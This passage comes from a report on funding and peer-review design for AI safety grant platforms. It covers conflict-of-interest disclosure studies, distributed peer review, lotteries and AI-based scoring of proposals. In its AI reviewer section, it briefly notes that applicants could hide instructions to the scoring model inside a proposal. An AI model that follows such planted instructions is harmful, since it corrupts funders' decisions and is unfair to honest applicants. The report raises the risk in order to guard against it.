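Disclosure increased the bias in the advice by about $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict subtracted about $6 from the advice instead of $3, but this wasn't enough to offset the extra bias, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may feel freer to do so once they have given a fair warning.

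Experts don't necessarily adjust better for disclosed conflicts of interest. In a trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly decided whether reviewers would see the authors' disclosures. Seeing them had no detectable effect on the scores. Many authors had nothing to disclose, but even when they did, scores hardly differed between reviewers who saw the disclosures and those who didn't.

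Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A donor in AI safety may feel similar pressure when turning down an endorser they will meet at the next conference. A platform could reduce it by displaying known ties itself and letting donors give anonymously.

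Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who had to disclose their choice were more likely to refuse it, so that they would have nothing to report. A platform can change its fees, and an evaluator can turn down paid work from an applicant, but an evaluator who once shared a house with an applicant can't undo that conflict.

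The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a duty to put the other person first, as in medicine. Manifund's regrantors may be closer to this situation than were the students, who advised strangers about coins, because regrantors spend money for a charitable purpose and have reputations to protect.

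A regrantor usually discloses a tie while announcing a grant, when it is too late for readers to adjust for the bias in that decision and only Manifund's staff can still stop the payment. The disclosure mainly helps later donors decide how much weight to give the grant as an endorsement.

### Which remedy fits which tie

| Tie | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The funder's own project or employer, a partner or a close relative | Someone else decides |
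| A close friend, housemate or current collaborator | Disclosure and a second funder with no tie |
| A former student, or work in the funder's own research area | Detailed disclosure, and a cap on large grants |
| Dependence on the same foundation | A second funder with separate money |
| An AI company, for projects about that company | Someone else decides |
| A percentage fee | A cap or a fixed payment |

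Withdrawal makes most sense for the ties at the top, because the bias is likely to be strong and disclosure can't remove it. The connected person should still supply facts in writing, including unfavourable ones. Where possible, the people who decide shouldn't know which colleague withdrew, since members of the Swedish committees were generous to each other's associates. Telling only the chair, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, would help with this and protect people's privacy.

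Requiring a second funder works better when the regrantor is a friend or collaborator of the applicant, because such people's knowledge is often too useful to lose. Manifund's funding minimums would make this easy to arrange. The connected regrantor could pledge most of the minimum, and the project would receive the money only if someone without a tie to the applicant supplied the rest. That person would have to look into the project independently, because a second gift would be a weak check if it were made only on the first regrantor's endorsement, as some of Timaeus's funding partly was.

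Caps keep regranting fast while limiting how much a biased decision can cost. A mentor might give a former student up to $10,000 alone and need a second funder for anything above that. Some readers wanted a similar limit in the 2023 dispute over Rachel Weinberg's regranting budget at Manifund. They thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for an employee to test the site. Chen objected that $10,000 pays for only a month or two of someone's salary, or about one grant. That is a fair objection to a cap on a whole budget, but a much weaker one to a cap on each grant to somebody the regrantor knows well.

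Paying evaluators a fixed fee per round would remove the financial incentive to recommend spending more. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons would still have a reason to do good work, because funders choose whom to follow.

One commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's rules argued that it would be better not to fund a project meant to reduce existential risk if it could get money only with the vote of the applicant's close friend. That would be too cautious for most projects, but sensible for the potentially harmful ones that ought to need a second approval anyway.

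## Tests of changes to the review process

A platform can change what reviewers see, when they see it, and who reviews. Research funders and observatories have tested several such changes, but they mostly measured agreement, speed or fairness, not how the chosen projects turned out.

### Private scores before discussion

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question privately. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and each expert can revise. This repeats until the answers settle. In related procedures, people estimate privately, discuss their estimates, and then estimate privately again. In both cases, people commit to a view before hearing anyone else's and can change their minds without backing down in public.

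ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, does something close to this every year. Each reviewer privately ranks ten proposals for telescope time and comments on them. Reviewers can then read each other's anonymous comments and change their rankings. Before 2021, ALMA used panels, whose members scored proposals privately and then met to discuss them. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares the two systems. Some of the panel figures below come from simulations based on the panels' scores.

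| | With optional written comments | With a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that dropped out of the top 15% | 6% | 31% |
| Two reviewers agree which of two proposals is better | 56–57% | 63–71% |
| Proposals ranked both first and last by different reviewers | 26% | 17% |

Random decisions would produce 50% agreement in the middle row. Meetings changed many more decisions than written comments did, and made reviewers agree more. But nobody checked the rankings against later scientific results, so it is unclear whether the meetings corrected mistakes or just made people conform.

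ALMA's reviewers changed only 6.5% of all rankings, mostly by one or two places, when they had the chance to read each other's comments. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment, medical faculty changed 47% of their scores after seeing invented scores. Comments without scores may sway reviewers less than scores do. However, the medical reviewers always saw scores that contradicted their own, and many of ALMA's reviewers skipped the optional step of reading comments. Figures from a 2025 survey imply that only about 63% of ALMA's reviewers completed this step. If so, those who did changed roughly 10% of their rankings.

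Sealing the first scores costs a platform little beyond a short delay. Grantmaking.ai's builders considered it for their first round and decided against it.

### Hidden totals and random order

A site where anyone can give money can't make every visitor submit a private score, but it could hide donation totals for the first few days and show comments in random order, so that early supporters don't influence later ones. The case for these changes is inferred from experiments on the harm from visible early support, such as the planted gifts on Kickstarter. The EA Forum hid its 2025 election count until 100 people had voted, but it had no comparison group.

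Showing comments in random order spreads attention more evenly. Suppose a proposal has 20 comments and each of 100 visitors reads the first three. If the order is fixed, the same three comments get all the readers. If it is random, each comment gets about 15. However, fewer people see the best comment than if it were always shown first. Hiding totals makes it harder for donors to judge whether a project is likely to reach its funding minimum, and some only want to pledge if it is.

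The NIH has proposed hiding its panels' scores from the staff who choose which grants to fund, apparently so that they consider the science more fully instead of following the rankings. Many researchers objected. One of them, DrugMonkey (2026), argued in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that selection may already work this way, recalling many excellent proposals from one panel that got no money. The evidence is weak because the NIH's overall success rate had also fallen, from about 20% to 13%. But the objection is reasonable, and a platform that hides early totals to keep reviewers independent should still give the funder all the scores at the end.

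### Hidden names

Hiding applicants' names should reduce favouritism towards famous people and friends. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) tried this in two rounds of the New Horizons scheme. In a round with 1,203 applications, a panel ranked the proposals without seeing names. The panel then learned who the applicants were and judged whether they could do the work, but this didn't change the ranking.

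Disabled applicants, women and people from ethnic minorities still won grants less often than others, but the gaps tended to be smaller than in comparable UKRI schemes that showed names, most clearly for ethnicity. UKRI doesn't consider this evidence definitive, because it covers only two rounds and the schemes differed in other ways (UKRI, 2025). At ALMA, people who applied every year lost some of their advantage after the observatory began obscuring who led each proposal, but first-time applicants still ranked lowest.

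Hiding applicants' names would be awkward on an open platform, because applicants need to tell people about their proposals and readers in a small field would recognise many of them anyway. Names also carry information, as they did for Hubinger when he funded Timaeus. New Horizons suggests a compromise in which reviewers score the idea first and see the name afterwards. A platform that kept scores from before and after reviewers saw the name could measure how much it had influenced them.

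Trattner and LaRosa (2026) argue in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that when AI makes every proposal well written, panels may rely more on track records, which partly reflect who received money in the past.

### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, each applicant reviews some of the other applications. In *Telescope time without tears* (2009), Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari proposed it for observatories, after Merrifield received 113 telescope applications to assess. The ALMA observatory adopted it in 2021 and now has about 1,000 reviewers a year, compared with about 150 under the panel system. ALMA rejects a team's proposal if the team doesn't finish its reviews.

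Applicants who review each other's proposals are about as consistent as panel members who haven't yet met. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 172 applicants to the European Southern Observatory volunteered to review each other's proposals, which the regular committee also judged. A proposal that one random group of three applicants put in the top quarter had about a 40% chance of being in another group's top quarter, compared with 25% by chance. Committee members were no more consistent before their meeting. However, the applicants' scores didn't affect who got telescope time, so applicants had no reason to cheat.

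The Volkswagen Foundation tried the method on 140 proposals for research in the humanities and cultural studies. Applicants scored four or five proposals each, while a panel of eight experts judged the same round separately. According to *Applicants as reviewers*, the applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel 11, but only three were on both lists. Random choices would have produced an average overlap of about 0.8 proposals. The applicants' list also depended heavily on who reviewed which proposals. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the ten proposals stayed on it.

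Eight of the applicants' ten other choices reached the panel's final stage, according to *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* by RoRI, a research institute that worked on the trial. The panel therefore didn't necessarily dislike those choices. RoRI also found that each person spent about 60% less time on reviews. But with 323 applicants reviewing, each proposal got at least three times as much attention as usual, so the total work went up.

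UKRI's own trial made decisions 53–65% faster than usual, saving about three months. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per application to 0.7 with nine, almost exactly as the standard formula for averaging independent reviews predicts. UKRI has since decided to use the method it tested more widely.

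ALMA's reviewers rated 10% of each other's written reviews as low quality, so an applicant who gets ten reviews has about a 65% chance of getting at least one that is low quality. They rated reviews by students and junior researchers about as highly as those by senior researchers. At the European Southern Observatory, graduate students' comments were rarely rated very helpful, but there the applicants whose work had been reviewed gave the ratings.

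For AI safety, the main attraction is that applicants could make up for the field's shortage of reviewers. But if 100 applicants each spent an hour on each of eight proposals, the reviews would take 800 hours, which is a lot for a round of $5,000 grants. UKRI has also piloted a process that takes less expert time, in which applicants pick the most competitive proposals and an independent panel judges only those (UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review*).

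### Stopping applicants from marking rivals down

People give their competitors lower scores when it helps them. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of the research, describes employees who gave worse grades to colleagues up for the same promotion. In another study it covers, people's assessments of each other became much less accurate when those assessments affected who would get a business grant.

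One remedy is to split the applicants into two pools, each of which reviews only the other's proposals. *A Computational Method to Address Strategic Behavior in Peer Review*, by Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, builds on a method that splits them at random. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026) sets out the rules for a funding round with two pools, in which scores given by Pool A applicants affect only the ranking of Pool B. This protects against applicants marking down their rivals only if each pool has its own share of the money. If UKRI merged the two lists and funded the best proposals overall, marking down Pool B would still help everyone in Pool A.

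UKRI also avoids assigning two applicants to review each other, which stops them from directly trading favourable reviews. Three applicants could still form a ring in which Ann favours Bob, Bob favours Carol and Carol favours Ann. Using two pools prevents this because each review must cross from one pool to the other, so a ring must have an even number of people. The smallest possible ring would have four people, who would need luck to form it because they don't choose whom they review.

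Moderators also check the reviews, and UKRI may reject the application of anyone who repeatedly gives low scores without good reasons. These rules make cheating harder, but UKRI had not yet evaluated how well they work in this round. The two pools can cause a problem in a small field, because if only four applicants understand a topic and they all end up in the same pool, none of them can review the others.

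### Lotteries among similar proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers fund the best proposals, reject the weak ones, and draw lots among those in between. Supporters argue that reviewers are bad at ranking good proposals, so a lottery loses little and gives lesser-known applicants a fairer chance.

UKRI's environmental research council used a partial lottery in a scheme with 606 applications and 112 awards. Differences in success rates between groups of applicants were typically about half as large as in earlier schemes. But these changes were small enough to be due to chance, the council had changed other rules at the same time, and some of the draws happened to be about as favourable as possible. A lottery also can't help applicants whom reviewers have already rejected, and a disproportionate number of these were from under-represented groups. After running simulations and trials, the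 UK Metascience Unit concluded that the evidence was too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool.

Small differences in scores at the cut-off can have lasting effects. Trattner and LaRosa cite a Dutch study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, which compared early-career researchers who had narrowly won or missed a grant with nearly identical scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding, partly because the losers applied less often. A lottery would still give winners this advantage, but it would stop a tiny and possibly meaningless difference in scores from deciding who gets it.

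For a platform, the stronger reason to use a lottery is to learn from the results. Suppose 20 proposals are too close to call and there is money for ten. Reviewers might pick 5.5 successful projects on average, while a lottery would pick five. But the lottery would also give the platform ten winners and ten comparable losers to follow. If 70% of the winners and 40% of the losers eventually carried out their projects, the platform would need about 42 of each, or just over four rounds, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

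### Making every scientist a funder

In 2014, the computer scientist Johan Bollen and his colleagues suggested funding science without grant proposals. Every scientist would get the same basic grant each year and would have to give a fixed share of everything they received to other scientists of their choice.

Suppose the basic grant is $100,000 and every scientist passes on half of what they receive. Once the amounts stabilize, the average scientist receives $200,000, half from the grant and half from colleagues, and keeps $100,000. A scientist whom nobody chooses receives only the grant and keeps $50,000, while one who receives $500,000 from colleagues on top of the grant keeps $300,000.

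Bollen's scheme would save the time people spend writing and reviewing applications, and everyone would get some funding. But it is close to a vote in which everyone knows the candidates. Friends could fund each other, and people would tend to choose scientists they had already heard of. It also assumes that a funder can list everyone who counts as a scientist, which is hard in AI safety, where many good applicants are new. Regranting is a smaller version of the same idea, though regrantors are selected and don't have to pass on part of their own research money. EA Community Choice is closer in that it gave budgets to anyone who qualified, but its results are weak evidence about Bollen's scheme because participants were choosing among causes as well as projects.

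### AI reviewers

AI models can read every proposal in minutes, so funders are testing whether the models score them well. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six models score 2,267 recent UK applications. The table shows how closely the best model's scores matched those of the original reviewers and panel members, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Average correlation | Reviewers | Panel members |
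|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| The model with one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model was nearly as good as a human reviewer at predicting what another reviewer would say, but much worse at predicting what a panel member would say. Yusuf suggests using models to find the weakest proposals or to replace one of several reviewers. The models tested were small and anyone can download them, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The test also measures agreement with experts who don't agree much with each other. A model that spotted good projects the experts had missed would score badly.

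Rejecting proposals on such scores would be risky. The model's correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, a funder that used the model to reject the bottom half would reject nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers put in their top tenth.

CRANE, a UKRI-supported network of cybersecurity researchers, used an AI tool to reject half of the applicants in a funding call before any human read their proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics objected, and within two weeks CRANE had promised to review every application again (Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026)). The second review could show how many good proposals the AI rejected, but only if the new reviewers don't know which proposals it rejected.

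UKRI itself had announced a safer approach two weeks before the story broke. Its list of changes to grant assessment includes a plan to run AI on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people made. Stafford (2025) calls a similar test of staff judgement a "shadow experiment", because it doesn't affect applicants. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes another UKRI-funded project, which set out to test AI in four roles, including third reviewer and summariser of human reviews.

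Applicants could also game an AI reviewer. If they know which model a platform uses, they can write ten versions of a proposal and submit the one the model scores highest. If the model's scores vary randomly with the wording, the highest-scoring of ten versions will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one, although the project is no better. Applicants could also hide instructions to the model in the text. Bias is harder to detect, because a model that imitates past reviewers may reproduce their preferences. A University of Sheffield project is studying how AI scores would affect equality among applicants.

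Manifund used Claude to rank its past regrants, but some of the grants' results were already known, so the ranking doesn't settle whether AI can choose good projects. An open platform could easily test AI on new proposals instead. UKRI bars its reviewers from entering applications into AI tools, partly to protect confidentiality, but proposals on Manifund are already public.

### A design for a small platform

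A small AI safety platform could combine several of these changes in one round to test whether discussion improves judgement. Suppose it has 60 proposals, four reviewers for each, and enough money for 30 grants.

1. Each applicant names a milestone that an outsider could check within a year.
2. For a week, the reviewers privately record the chance that the project will reach its milestone, how valuable that would be, their reasons, and any ties to the applicant. The site hides all comments and donation totals.
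3. The site publishes everything at once and opens the page to public comments, in random order for the first two days.
4. After a week of discussion, the reviewers privately make new forecasts. The site publishes these next to the old ones, and the funder decides.
5. A year later, someone who wasn't a reviewer checks which projects reached their milestones.

The platform could then compare the two sets of forecasts. In this invented example, each forecast is the average of four reviewers' estimates, and the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, as in the Brier score.

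| Project | Before discussion | After discussion | Reached milestone? | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 60% | 75% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Research tool | 70% | 50% | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Newsletter | 55% | 40% | Yes | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Discussion improved forecasts for two projects and worsened them for one, but three projects are too few to show whether it helps in general. If discussion moves forecasts in the right direction 70% of the time, the platform would need about 47 funded projects, or two rounds, for an 80% chance of showing that this is better than a coin toss. If discussion helps only 60% of the time, it would need about 194 projects, or six to seven rounds.

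If the funder picks projects by their second forecasts, it will tend to choose those whose second forecasts are too high, which would make discussion look worse than it is. Choosing by the average of both forecasts would largely avoid this. Discussion could also look better than it is if it just makes people more pessimistic and most projects fail. The platform should check whether the second forecasts separate successes from failures better than the first ones do, not only whether they are lower.

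Reviewers might also improve because they had another week to think. To rule this out, the platform could randomly choose half of the proposals and ask their reviewers for a second forecast before showing them anything. This experiment would be better but much larger. To distinguish a 65% success rate with discussion from a 50% rate without it, the platform would need about 170 funded projects in each half, more than Manifund funded in all of 2025. Several platforms could share the work by using the same form.

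Within weeks, the platform would learn how much reviewers converge, whether they move towards the view of the most famous person in the group, and which comments change their minds. It could also seal an AI model's forecasts in the first week, at almost no cost, and compare them with the reviewers' forecasts a year later.

| Part of the design | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Private scores, then a chance to revise | ALMA's practice since 2021, without data on accuracy |
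| Forecasts of checkable milestones | Open Philanthropy's and GiveWell's records |
| A week without visible totals | Inference from experiments on the harm totals do |
| Random comment order | Inference |
| Comparing both sets of forecasts with results | Inference |

The reviewers would do most of the work. At 45 minutes per proposal, the first week would take them 180 hours in total, and the discussion would add more. Two weeks of review would also be too slow for an applicant who needs money within days, so the platform would have to let regrantors fund urgent projects separately and exclude those projects from the comparison.
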